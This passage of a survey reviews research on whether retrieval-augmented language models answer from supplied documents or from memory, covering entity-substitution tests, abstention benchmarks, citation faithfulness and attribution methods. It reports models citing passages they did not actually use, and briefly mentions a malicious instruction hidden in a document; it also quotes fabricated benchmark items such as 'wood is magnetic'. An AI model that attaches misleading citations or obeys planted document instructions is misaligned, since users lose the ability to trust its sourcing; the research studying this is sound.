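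Results from 2026 are harder to compare with these because they come from other datasets. In the study by Valjakka and colleagues, GPT-5.4 matched the annotator on 86% of the 900 answers and Claude Opus 4.7 on 88%, but only when the models judged factual correctness. Volodichev and colleagues found that their small detectors matched or beat specialized grounding checkers with up to 7 billion weights.

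Volodichev and colleagues also found a flaw in HaluBench, one of their three test sets. They trained a simple word-counting classifier on its answers without showing it any documents. Given one supported and one unsupported answer, the classifier rated the unsupported one as more suspicious 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A checker tested on the original dataset could therefore score well from the wording of the answers alone, without comparing them to the documents. The researchers filtered the dataset before using it.

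## Experiments that change or remove the documents

A model can remember an answer that is also in the documents, so neither a checker's verdict nor an accuracy score shows which source it used. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) asked GPT-4o nearly 1,300 questions with and without a document containing the answer. It got 94.1% right with the document and 46.7% without, so about half of its correct answers with the document could have come from parametric knowledge. For questions about recent news stories, the scores were 97.1% and 8.8%, so the document must have supplied nearly all the answers.

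Researchers can test whether a reply comes from the documents or from the model's memory by altering the documents so that the two lead to different replies. Suppose a model has learned that the Harbour Museum is in the Old Docks district. Changing sentence D to "The Harbour Museum is in the Riverside district" is not enough, because B and C still place the museum in the Old Docks. If the researcher also changes C to "Pier 4 is in the Riverside district", a model that answers "Riverside" has used the documents, and one that answers "the Old Docks" has used its memory. The researcher can instead delete C and D, which leaves abstention as the only grounded reply. Either way, the alteration has to break every minimal evidence set for the original answer, because otherwise the researcher could mistake a grounded answer for recall.

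### Swapping the answer inside a passage

The usual way to create a conflict is entity substitution, which Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, turned into an automatic procedure. One of their questions asks whom the US fought in the First World War, and the passage reports that it declared war on Germany in April 1917. The procedure has four steps:

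1. A program recognises the answer, "Germany", as a named entity and records its type (person, date, number, organisation or place).
2. It picks another answer of the same type at random from the dataset, in this case "Taiwan".
3. It replaces every "Germany" in the passage with "Taiwan", which becomes the correct answer.
4. The model answers the question again, using the altered passage.

The model, a version of T5 trained on questions from Google searches, still answered "Germany", although the word was no longer in the passage.

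Longpre and colleagues used only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage. They counted how often it now gave the original answer (p_o), the substitute (p_s) or something else, and calculated a memorization ratio:

M = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

If a model gives the original answer 20 times in 100, the substitute 50 times and something else 30 times, the ratio is 20/(20 + 50), or 29%. The calculation excludes the other 30 answers, although many of them are also failures. In a sample of 40 such answers, nearly half appeared nowhere in the passage. One model answer was "the oiled bird", given for an altered passage that gave "Chile" as the meaning of "El Pollo Loco".

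The ratio was 29.5% for questions the model had seen in training, 27.1% for new questions whose answers had appeared in training, and 1.5% for new questions with unfamiliar answers. On familiar material, the ratio rose with model size, from under 15% at 60 million weights to at least 50% at 11 billion. Training on poor search results made models ignore passages more often, presumably because the passages had rarely helped.

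Some of the failures are unrelated to memory. When Longpre and colleagues replaced an answer with another name for the same thing, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter", the model gave neither name at least 15% of the time. Human graders picked the intended answer 82% of the time when they read the substituted passages, compared with 91% for the originals, so clumsy editing would lower even a perfect reader's score. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024) describes entity substitution as the most popular test of conflicting knowledge and notes that it can make the passage ungrammatical. Many later researchers have had a language model rewrite the text instead.

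### What makes a model follow the document

For ClashEval, Wu and colleagues varied how wrong the document was. Their questions cover drug doses, news, dates, Olympic records, names and places. They multiplied most numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and moved years by up to a century. For names and places they made slight, significant and comical changes, so that "Bob Green" became "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" or "Blob Lawnface". They also recorded each model's answer without a document.

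The table separates cases where only the model's own answer was right from cases where only the document was right. The remaining replies matched neither the model's own answer nor the document.

| Model | False document: followed it | False document: kept own answer | Correct document: followed it | Correct document: kept own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 90.1% | 4.2% |
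| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 88.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 86.0% | 7.4% |
| Llama-3 | 52.9% | 20.8% | 79.3% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 90.3% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 84.1% | 5.7% |

Wu and colleagues count following a false document as an error, so Claude Opus ranks first. Under a closed-world standard, it would rank last on the same figures because it answered from the false documents least often. But no model's answers violated the standard prompt, which said to use the supplied text and did not forbid using anything else.

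On average, the more a document's answer departed from the model's own, the less often the model followed it. For example, the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation is 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. It followed documents that gave 30 mg and 45 mg, but went back to 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg. It also went back to 20 mg when the document gave 12 mg, even though 12 is closer to 20 than 30 or 45 is. Longpre and colleagues saw something similar with nonsensical swaps. When they replaced a number or date with a name in familiar material, their model gave its original answer at least 83% of the time.

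A model's confidence in its own answer also affects whether it follows the document. Wu and colleagues measured this confidence as the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer when it had no document. For each 10-point rise in that probability, the model became 1 to 4.5 points less likely to follow the document, depending on the subject and the model.

Prompt wording changed both effects. A strict prompt told the model to use only the supplied text, and a loose one invited it to use its judgement. Under the loose prompt, the model followed the document less often, and its own confidence mattered more.

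Models followed a document less often when they were also given others. When the researchers added four related documents to the altered one, GPT-4o's rate of following a false document fell from 58% to 38%. Claude Opus's rate of following correct documents also fell, from 90% to 78%. A model given a long corpus will therefore probably follow each passage less often than these single-document tests suggest.

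These results are a problem for closed-world grounding because people often consult a document when its contents are unusual. A model cannot easily distinguish a contract with a strange clause, or a study with a surprising result, from a false document.

### Fabricated evidence and newer models

A single altered word is weak evidence against what a model has learned. For *FaithEval*, Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025) had a language model write several paragraphs of false evidence for each of about 1,000 multiple-choice questions from school science. One question is why a tree branch floats on water. In the supplied text, wood is magnetic and early shipbuilders made use of this, so the grounded answer is that wood is magnetic. The text must also leave out that wood is buoyant, or it would support the real answer too.

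FaithEval has two other tasks. In 2,400 questions, the text lacks a detail needed for the answer. For example, a passage gives the share of Dallas commuters who drove alone in 2009, but its figures for carpooling and public transport are from 2015. The question is which of these last two groups was larger in 2009, and the model should answer "unknown". The remaining 1,500 questions come with contradictory documents. In one example, the tiger in *Life of Pi* is called Richard Parker in one document and William Shakespeare in another, and the model should answer "conflict". The prompts include an instruction to use only the supplied text. In these two tasks, they also specify the word to use when the text has no answer or more than one.

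Ming and colleagues tested 18 models that were available by September 2024. The best model from each of seven developers scored between 30.3% and 76.8% on the three tasks combined, and larger models were not reliably better. *HalluLens* (2025), which reviews tests of hallucination, identifies the false-science questions as the hardest and notes that models often relied on common sense.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, provide results for newer models. Their benchmark, PFaithBench, covers 39 open-weight models with up to 70 billion weights, some of which can reason at length before they answer. One part asks the same 791 questions with a true passage and with a false one. The questions come from ConFiQA, a collection introduced in *Context-DPO* (2024), for which GPT-4 wrote questions about single facts or chains of up to four. The table shows how often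 a selection of models gave the answer that the passage supported:

| Model | True passage | False passage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning on | 89.6% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning off | 88.4% | 47.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 85.5% | 42.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 86.4% | 34.5% |
| Phi-4 | 83.2% | 27.3% |

The models scored 83% to 90% on the true passages, but none did better than 54.2% on the false ones, even though the prompt told every model to answer only from the context. Accuracy on the true passages therefore did not show how badly these models would do when a passage contradicted what they had learned. Answering from memory probably does not explain the whole gap. Phi-4 abstained on 24.3% of the false passages and 8.5% of the true ones, so it seems to have sometimes treated an unbelievable passage as if it contained no answer.

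### Sorting questions by whether the text is sufficient

Conflict tests require false documents. Tests with missing evidence are closer to a real search that returns related but unhelpful pages.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context C as sufficient for a question Q if there is some answer A′ that is plausible given the information in C. Applying this definition does not require knowing the official answer, and a false text can be sufficient. The reader may combine facts but may not guess a missing one. A text that says Bob's mother was born in New York is insufficient for the question of where Bob was born. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, since there is a Paris in Texas, but it becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille.

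People labelled 115 difficult examples by this definition, and the researchers compared the judgements of several automatic raters with those labels. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, agreed with the human label 93.0% of the time. Its published scores imply that it wrongly rejected 4 of 62 sufficient texts and wrongly accepted 4 of 53 insufficient ones. The entailment model TRUE agreed 82.6% of the time, even though it also received the official answer.

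Joren and colleagues used Gemini to sort about 1,450 questions from three test sets by whether the supplied text was sufficient to answer them. In Musique, whose questions require facts from several passages, the text was insufficient for 55.4% of the questions.

When the text was insufficient, models tended to answer wrongly more often than they abstained, especially if a question needed several facts. They still answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient text correctly. Some of the correct answers were lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions, and a few reflected mistakes by the rater, but parametric knowledge probably explains most of them. For example, one question asks what role an actress from a certain film played in the sitcom *Married... with Children*. The text listed the film's actresses without their sitcom roles, so the model had to know the role already. Joren and colleagues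 regard such answers as useful, but under closed-world grounding they are hallucinations.

Supplying text also made models abstain less often. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question when it had no text and on 18.6% when it had some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 84.1% to 52%. Some of this drop is appropriate, because the text often contained the answer. But the high rate of wrong answers on insufficient text suggests that related material makes models more likely to answer even when it doesn't contain the answer.

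If questions are sorted by whether their text is sufficient, the ones with insufficient text may also be harder in other ways. Deleting the evidence for a given question avoids this problem because the question stays the same.

### Deleting the evidence for a question

In *Know Or Not*, Foo, Prasad and Khoo (2025) describe a way for any organisation to run a deletion test on its own documents. A language model breaks the documents into single facts and writes one question and answer for each. A filter discards questions that are too similar to one another. The program then asks each question, withholding the fact it came from but keeping the others available. Since the remaining facts should not contain the answer, the researchers only need to check whether the model abstained, without judging whether the documents support its response.

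They applied the method to 331 questions about Singapore's rules on immigration, pensions, health insurance and driving, in a benchmark called PolicyBench. The model was GPT-4o. With no documents and only a basic instruction to cite sources and report when it found nothing relevant, it abstained 1.8% of the time. The table shows how often it abstained when it had other facts to read:

| Instruction | All other facts supplied | Five closest facts supplied |
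|---|---|---|
| Cite sources and report if nothing is relevant | 26.6% | 40.2% |
| Use only the context and abstain if it lacks the answer | 49.2% | 60.7% |
| Treat the context as a narrator's words and give the narrator's opinion | 32.0% | 38.4% |

Even in the best case, GPT-4o answered 39.3% of the questions without evidence, and only a third of those answers were at least partly correct. About a quarter of all the questions therefore got a mostly wrong answer, despite a strict instruction. By contrast, Google's product was right more often than not in the test with 18 missing answers. Details of Singapore's policies are presumably harder to recall than the facts in that test, so the same failure to abstain led to wrong answers much more often.

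PolicyBench's filter compares the wording and meaning of individual questions and answers, so it can miss an answer that follows from two of the remaining facts together. For example, if the withheld fact were D, the filter could leave both B and C in place. PolicyBench also never asks a question whose evidence is present, so a chatbot that refused every request would score 100%.

Zhang and colleagues fixed the second problem by asking every question twice, once with the evidence and once without. For questions that need several facts, they replaced one of the facts with an irrelevant one. For the rest, a language model removed the key information or made it vague, and two postgraduate students checked the rewritten texts and discarded more than a fifth of them. A model over-answers if it replies without the evidence, and over-abstains if it declines when the evidence is there. Under the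 strictest score, a model gets credit only if it answers correctly with the evidence and abstains without it.

Separate scores for answering and abstaining don't show how often a model gets both right on the same question. Gemma-4-31B answered correctly 76.5% of the time with the evidence and abstained 77.0% of the time without it, but it did both for only 57.6% of questions. The best score on this stricter measure was 64.4%, for Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning on.

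All but a few of the 39 models over-answered more than they over-abstained. Every model sometimes gave the correct answer after the researchers removed the evidence, and within most families the larger models did so more often. Longpre and colleagues had found the same link between model size and recall five years earlier.

Reasoning usually made over-answering worse. Twelve of the Qwen models can run with reasoning on or off, and in ten of them it raised the rate, often by more than 20 points. In the table, each figure is an average over the benchmark's four sets of questions:

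| Model | Over-answering, reasoning off | Over-answering, reasoning on | Over-abstention, reasoning off | Over-abstention, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 33.8% | 56.4% | 8.1% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32.1% | 17.3% | 5.6% | 8.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 30.4% | 53.5% | 5.6% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27.9% | 56.6% | 6.4% | 2.1% |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the cause may be training that rewards correct final answers and treats every abstention as a mistake. Under such training, guessing never scores worse than abstaining. The exception, Qwen3.5-9B, shows that reasoning does not always have this effect. The study leaves out the leading commercial models, which are much larger and may behave differently.

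### Instructions and checks before answering

An instruction to use only the documents is easy to add, and in PolicyBench the strict wording raised abstention by 20 to 23 points over the basic wording. The experiment doesn't show how many good answers the strict wording would also have suppressed. In PFaithBench, every model was given such an instruction, and over-answering was still the more common error.

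A stronger measure is to check whether the documents are sufficient before the model answers, and to abstain if they are not. Abbes and colleagues trained several small models to do this. The best, RoBERTa-large, was right 90.2% of the time on SQuAD 2.0 and 88.5% on a set of questions about news articles. GPT-4o, given only a prompt, scored 95.5% and 98.1%. RoBERTa-large needs about a fifteenth of the computation of a Llama model with 8 billion weights, so a company could run it on every question. However, an error rate of about 10% is still high if many of the errors are needless refusals.

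Joren and colleagues considered this kind of check too strict, because it discards correct answers that models give without sufficient text. They trained a simple statistical model to predict wrong answers from the sufficiency label and the language model's own estimate of its confidence. The operator chooses a threshold below which the system abstains. Compared with using confidence alone, the method raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2 to 10 percentage points for Gemini, GPT and Gemma. The gain depended on the dataset and on how many questions the system answered, and for one combination of model and dataset the sufficiency label gave no improvement.

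That design is sensible for a general assistant but wrong for closed-world grounding, because it lets through any answer the model confidently recalls. Closed-world grounding requires the heavy-handed check. On the 115 labelled examples, using Gemini as the check would have caused needless abstentions on 4 of the 62 sufficient texts, or about 6%. It would not have guaranteed grounded answers on the other 58, since the model could still have answered from memory.

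### Training models to use the text or abstain

Altered documents can also be used for training. Longpre and colleagues added substituted passages to T5's training data, so that memorised answers were wrong on those examples. The memorization ratio for familiar questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. Accuracy on unaltered questions with unfamiliar answers rose from 32.9% to 40.0%, but accuracy on the training questions fell from 70.9% to 64.9%, probably because the model had been answering some of them from memory instead of from the passages.

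That training did not teach the model to abstain. Joren and colleagues tried to teach models this by replacing some of the answers in the training data with "I don't know". The trained models often gave more correct answers, but they still made things up more often than they abstained. When training made Mistral 3 abstain more often, it also made the model give fewer correct answers.

Zhang and colleagues had more success with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Without evidence, an abstention earned +1 and any answer −1. With evidence, a correct answer earned +1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention −1. They trained each model on pairs, so that it saw the same question with and without its evidence. These are the results, averaged over the four sets of questions:

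| Model | Over-answering before | Over-answering after | Over-abstention before | Over-abstention after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.7% | 13.8% | 8.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.7% | 17.4% | 32.0% | 14.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.3% | 9.2% | 18.6% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.2% | 20.3% | 10.8% | 19.0% |

Training reduced Llama-3.1-8B's over-answering by 35 points and raised its over-abstention by only 3. Over-abstention rose more for Qwen3-1.7B, while two of the models improved on both measures. The training data came from the same pipeline as the test data, which inflates the results, but the models also improved on ConFiQA questions, which came from a source not used in training.

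The pairing was essential. In another version, the researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B single-fact questions with their evidence and several-fact questions without it. The model then abstained on 95.6% of the several-fact questions when the evidence was present and answered 83.2% of the single-fact questions when the evidence was missing. It had apparently learned to respond to the type of question and made little use of the text. A developer who tested only on data arranged the same way would have seen nearly perfect scores.

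The mix of examples also affects the trade-off between answering and refusing. More examples with evidence made models answer more often, and more examples without evidence made them refuse more often, in both cases including when they should not have. The right mix depends on the use, because the relative harm of a missed answer and an invented one differs between, for example, a tool that searches patient records for allergies and one that answers questions about a staff handbook.

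### Answers assembled from exact quotations

A model has much less chance to add facts if a program copies the evidence into the answer word for word. Kovács, Schmitt and Recski (2025), in *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, built such a system for a competition on questions about hospital patients' notes. A model first marks the sentences in the notes that are relevant to the question. A language model then drafts a template with an introductory phrase and empty slots, and the program fills the slots with the marked sentences, unchanged.

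Their system scored 42.0 overall, against 30.7 for the organisers' baseline, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The overall score combines how well a system chose its evidence with how similar its answers were to reference answers. The system found 56.8% of the essential sentences, compared with 21.9% for the baseline, but only 48.1% of the sentences it cited were essential, compared with 71.6% for the baseline. None of the competition's scores measures abstention, so it is unknown how often the system needlessly refused to answer.

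Exact copying does not make the whole answer grounded. One question concerns a patient who had an emergency operation on a ruptured aneurysm. The answer template opens with the statement that the repair "was performed due to" the items that follow, and one of the copied items is that the surgical wound is healing well. Every copied sentence is in the notes, but combined with the template, they imply that the healing wound was a reason for the operation. Kovács and colleagues acknowledge that templates can introduce errors of framing. The competition also limited answers to 75 words, so the system often had to use a language model to condense the quotations, and their exact wording was no longer guaranteed.

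### Whether a model should follow a false document

Wu and colleagues argue that a model should not simply repeat whatever the supplied text contains. They point to Google's AI summaries, which advised people to eat rocks and put glue on pizza, presumably because the search had found joke pages. In the more serious olanzapine example, a model that accepts 45 mg from a faulty document may pass on a dose 50% above the maximum. By this reasoning, a high score on false documents shows that a model accepts errors too readily.

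The paper's remedy compares the model's confidence in its answers with and without the document and keeps the answer whose confidence ranks higher. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, but also made the model about four times as likely to stick to a wrong answer when the document was right. That trade-off is worthwhile for a search engine that reads unvetted web pages, but not for a lawyer asking about a contract, because the model's memory has no authority over what the contract says.

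The defense of closed-world grounding is that the standard measures where an answer came from. Researchers use false documents to show whether an answer came from the document or from the model's memory, not because they want false answers. As with the "according to" test, the reliability of the documents is a separate question. A model that overrides a document whenever the document seems wrong keeps the user from learning what it contains, and the model will also override correct documents when its memory is out of date.

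This reply is right about measurement, but it does not remove the danger to a patient. As with the warning about warfarin and aspirin, the model can report the document's dose and add a labelled note that the figure conflicts with what it learned in training. FaithEval accepts a response that mentions the expected answer, but one of the measures in *Context-DPO* excludes responses that also give the original fact. Training a model to score well on the stricter measure could teach it to omit useful warnings.

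Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?* that methods for making models more factual can make them less faithful to the supplied text.

Tests with missing or contradictory evidence mostly avoid the objection, because they reward a model for abstaining or for reporting that two documents disagree, and neither response is false or misleading. *Thomson* (2026), which describes further training of frontier models, uses only the 3,900 FaithEval questions of these two kinds and leaves out the questions based on false science. It explains that these tasks were chosen because they resemble legal work, where case files are often incomplete and a search can return documents that contradict each other.

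## Whether the cited passage produced the answer

Altering the documents shows whether a model follows them, but not whether a particular cited passage produced the answer. When a model cites sentence D in an answer about the Harbour Museum, it may have read the museum's district in D, or it may have known the district already and then looked for a passage that fits.

### Support and use

Suppose a user supplies the four original sentences and asks which district the museum is in. One model copies its answer from D ("The Harbour Museum is in the Old Docks district"). Another learned the district in training, writes the same sentence from memory, and cites D because the words match. The outputs are identical, so a checker that judges whether the cited passage supports the answer will rightly pass both.

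Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, use the term post-rationalization for when a model recalls an answer from memory and then cites a passage that supports it. They call a citation correct if the passage supports the statement, and faithful if the passage also had a causal effect on it. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, distinguish corroborative attribution, which finds passages that support a statement, from contributive attribution, which finds the passages that led the model to make it.

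A model can also use a passage that doesn't support its claim. If it misreads passage A and answers that the museum was rebuilt in 1931, a search for passages that support the answer finds none, but a search for the passage the model used should find A and show the reader where the mistake came from.

Closed-world grounding requires only that the supplied documents support the answer, so the answer from the model that recalled it is grounded. A reader who just needs a checkable answer can reasonably ignore whether the model got it from the cited passage. D is equally good evidence for the district either way, and people also look up references for things they already know.

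That argument works for a single answer whose citation somebody opens, but it is much weaker for a system that will answer thousands of questions with few checks. If the museum moves and the operator updates the documents, the copying model's answer changes, while the recalling model may still answer "the Old Docks". If a user asks about the exhibits, which the documents don't mention, the copying model has nothing to copy and should abstain. The recalling model may answer "ships" and cite B, the sentence about Pier 4. An operator who tests only questions whose answers are the same in the documents and the model's memory will not anticipate this difference.

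### Moving a citation by planting a few words

Wallat and colleagues reasoned that if a model cites a passage because it used it, adding irrelevant text elsewhere should not move the citation, provided the answer stays the same. They tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights that the company Cohere designed for RAG, on questions from Google searches:

1. The model answers a question from five Wikipedia passages and cites them.
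2. The researchers take a short cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and append it to a different document.
3. The model answers again with the altered document among its sources.
4. The researchers check whether it now cites the altered document for that phrase.

The old phrase appeared in 63% to 70% of the new answers. In those answers, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if it was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else.

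Wallat and colleagues conclude that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, but their test can't establish this. It covers one model and one set of questions, and it has no control run to measure how often the citations would have moved anyway. It also tests only the citation, and a model could read the district in D and then cite the wrong passage, so a citation that moves does not prove that the answer came from memory.

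Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model. In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. The researchers then appended the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the article on Ledger was still there.

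The control matters most for documents that the model had already cited for another sentence. The model cited these somewhere in its answer 79% to 90% of the time after planting, but 100% of the time without it, so the high rate alone doesn't show that planting caused the citations. For relevant but uncited passages, the control rate is zero by design, because removing the planted words restores the original prompt. In these passages, the citation followed the planted words for 14.0% of claims on the Google questions, and for 14.8%, 9.1% and 2.9% on three other question sets.

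These rates are far below 57%, and the reason is unclear. The models and citation rules both differ. Khan and Bhuyan allowed exactly one citation per sentence, so the model had to drop the original source to cite the altered one, whereas Command R+ could cite both.

The researchers also tested three search agents that developers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse. The experiment would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points or more. However, the agents had been trained to run their own searches, and in this experiment they received five fixed passages instead.

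Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another reading of the planting test, in which citing the altered passage may be a fair response to an instruction to answer from the passages, because the passage now contains the planted words. If a researcher appends "in the Old Docks district" to sentence A, which is about the museum, a reader could well take A to place the museum there, and citing it would be reasonable. The same words at the end of a text about a lighthouse would not support an answer about the museum. Nobody has checked by hand how many of the moved citations are of each kind.

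### Remembered answers with citations attached

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) applied the substitution test from the previous section to answers with citations. They replaced a date or number throughout the passages with a false one.

In five sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Llama model, some of the claims that could be classified came from memory. The share was lowest, at 1.2%, for the smallest model, which has half a billion weights, and reached 13.3% for the largest Qwen, which has 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest share, 15.7%, although it is smaller than the largest Qwen. In the four models with more than 1.5 billion weights, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, about the same share as for claims from the passages, so a citation did not indicate that the model had used a document.

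The rates depend heavily on how far the edit moves a date. When the researchers moved dates by 2 to 5 years, 4.6% of Qwen2.5-7B's claims came from memory. The share rose to 8.2% at 18 to 40 years and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. As in the tests by Wu and colleagues, implausible values made the model rely more on its memory, so the test partly creates the behaviour it measures. An early version of the test also left the passages' titles unedited. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could then give the year as 2029 in its text, and a model that took 2016 from the title would appear to be answering from memory. Correcting this roughly halved the rates.

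Abbas and colleagues also ran an entailment model on the claims, and it did no better than chance at identifying the remembered ones. They attribute this to the nature of the problem, since a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. That explanation fits unaltered documents, where the passage does support the claim, but in their experiment the edit had removed the remembered value from every passage. A good checker would have rejected those claims as unsupported, so the result mostly shows that small entailment models are poor at detecting a changed number.

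In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model gave both the document's value and the value it remembered, and objected that the source seemed wrong. This was better than either copying or recalling alone, and it is similar to the labelled note that would have helped with the faulty olanzapine dose.

### Measuring a passage's effect by removing it

A more general way to test whether the model used a passage is to remove passages and measure how much less likely the model becomes to write the same answer. The simplest version, leave-one-out, removes each passage in turn. This resembles the deletion method for finding a minimal evidence set, but it measures the model's probability of giving the answer instead of a checker's judgment of whether the evidence supports it.

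Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed ContextCite, which removes random groups of passages instead. Let v be a list of ones and zeros recording which of the d passages remain. Let f(v) be the probability that the model writes its original response R to the question Q when it has only those passages:

f(v) = p(R | passages kept by v, Q)

Probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1, which makes them awkward to fit with a straight line, so ContextCite converts them to log-odds and fits a linear model:

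log [f(v) / (1 − f(v))] ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

The weight wᵢ is the score of passage i. The fitting method, LASSO, minimizes the squared error plus a penalty on the total size of the weights, which sets most of the weights to zero. This suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 random removals were enough for a text of 98 sentences, while leave-one-out would have needed 98.

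To see how the scores behave, take three corpora of three sentences each. All contain A, which has only dates and no effect on the answer "the Old Docks". The first also contains D and a new sentence, G: "The Old Docks district is home to the Harbour Museum." Either of these is enough for the answer. The second contains B and C, which support the answer only together. The third is the same as the first, but the model already knows the district. The probabilities are invented, and the fitted scores use all eight combinations of passages with no LASSO penalty:

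| | D and G, either is enough | B and C, both needed | D and G, answer remembered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability with both passages | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Probability with only one of them | 90% | 10% | 93% |
| Probability with neither | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| Leave-one-out score of each (drop in log-odds) | 0.75 | 5.14 | 0.36 |
| Fitted score of each | 2.57 | 2.57 | 0.37 |

In the first column, removing either D or G alone lowers the probability only from 95% to 90%, because the other passage is still there. Leave-one-out therefore makes both passages look unimportant, although the model would almost never give the answer if both were removed. The random removals sometimes take out both, so the fitted model gives each passage half of their joint effect.

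The fitted scores are limited too, because they are the same in the first two columns. They can't distinguish two passages that are each sufficient from two that are sufficient only together, whereas leave-one-out can.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on question answering and news summaries with two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. With 32 removals, it predicted the effect of removing sentences at least as well as leave-one-out and methods based on attention, gradients or similarity of wording. When a malicious instruction hidden in a document had changed the model's response, ContextCite ranked that instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

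Removing the passage tells us much less about whether the model answered from memory. The scores in the third column are low because the model would have given the same answer without the passage. They measure whether the model needed the passage, so they can't rule out that it read the district in D this time and had its memory only as a backup.

Abbas and colleagues found that this is a serious problem in practice. They gave several methods pairs of claims, in effect, with one claim from memory and one from the passages, and measured how often each method picked out the remembered one. Guessing would score 50%. These are averages over the six models:

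| Method | Picked the remembered claim |
|---|---|
| Entailment model | 51% |
| Leave-one-out | 61% |
| Probability of the whole sentence, with and without passages | 67% |
| Prediction at the disputed date or number, with and without passages | 79% |

They ran ContextCite itself only on Qwen2.5-7B, where it scored 51%, against 54% for leave-one-out.

Even the best method mostly detects which answers the model already knows. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the tested values without any passages, but it followed the altered passages for 191 of them. A detector that flags every answer the model already knew would therefore be wrong most of the time. At most 45% of the individual claims flagged using the best signal came from memory.

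### Signals inside the model

Other researchers look for signs of copying and recall in the model's internal activity. *ReDeEP* (2024) is an early example for RAG systems. *LUMINA* separately estimates use of the documents, from a distance between probability distributions, and use of stored knowledge, from how the predicted word changes across the model's layers. *Information Flow Reveals When to Trust Language Models* traces how much each word of the documents contributes to the output across all layers, because earlier methods looked at only a few.

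*Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, few of which are active at once. The method takes each feature's highest activation in the answer and keeps the features most informative about whether people labelled the answer a hallucination. A simple classifier then uses these features to predict the label.

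Such labels are a poor test of whether the model used the passage. If the model recalls a true claim and then matches it with a fitting passage, the claim counts as supported, and a detector trained on the labels learns to pass it. A detector can therefore be very good at finding unsupported claims, like the small readers Volodichev and colleagues built, without revealing where the supported ones came from. Testing that would require labels from altered documents. Abbas and colleagues had such labels and found that the model's output probabilities, measured while the passages were present, carried no usable information about the source. They did not test attention or other internal activity, which might do better.

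*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) examines citation using activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another to find which parts change the output. In Llama-3.1-8B, many components together determined whether the model added a citation, and they relied heavily on whether the document and the question mentioned the same person or thing. That would explain why a few planted words can move a citation. But the experiment used one document at a time and did not trace how the model produces the answer, so it can't show whether answering and citing are separate processes.

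### Training with Merlin and Morgana

The German company Aleph Alpha has tried to train models to depend on the documents and to measure how far they do. Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues (2025), in *Bounding Hallucinations*, adapt an idea from complexity theory, in which a verifier called Arthur has to accept good proofs and resist bad ones. Arthur is the language model. Merlin and Morgana are procedures that hide parts of the documents, Merlin to help Arthur and Morgana to mislead it. Each training step works as follows:

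1. A program hides one sentence at a time, by blocking the model's attention to it, and records how the probability of the correct answer changes.
2. Merlin hides the sentences that Arthur can best do without. Morgana hides the ones whose loss makes a wrong answer most likely. Each hides about 60% of the text.
3. Arthur answers from the full text, from Merlin's version and from Morgana's, without knowing which is which.
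4. Training rewards a correct answer on the first two. On Morgana's version, it rewards either a correct answer or an abstention.

With the museum corpus, Merlin might leave C and D, and Morgana might leave A and B. Arthur should answer "the Old Docks" when given C and D, and abstain when given A and B. Like the paired training that Zhang and colleagues used, this penalizes both always answering and always refusing. But nobody has to write unanswerable questions, because Morgana keeps making new ones from whatever sentences the model currently relies on.

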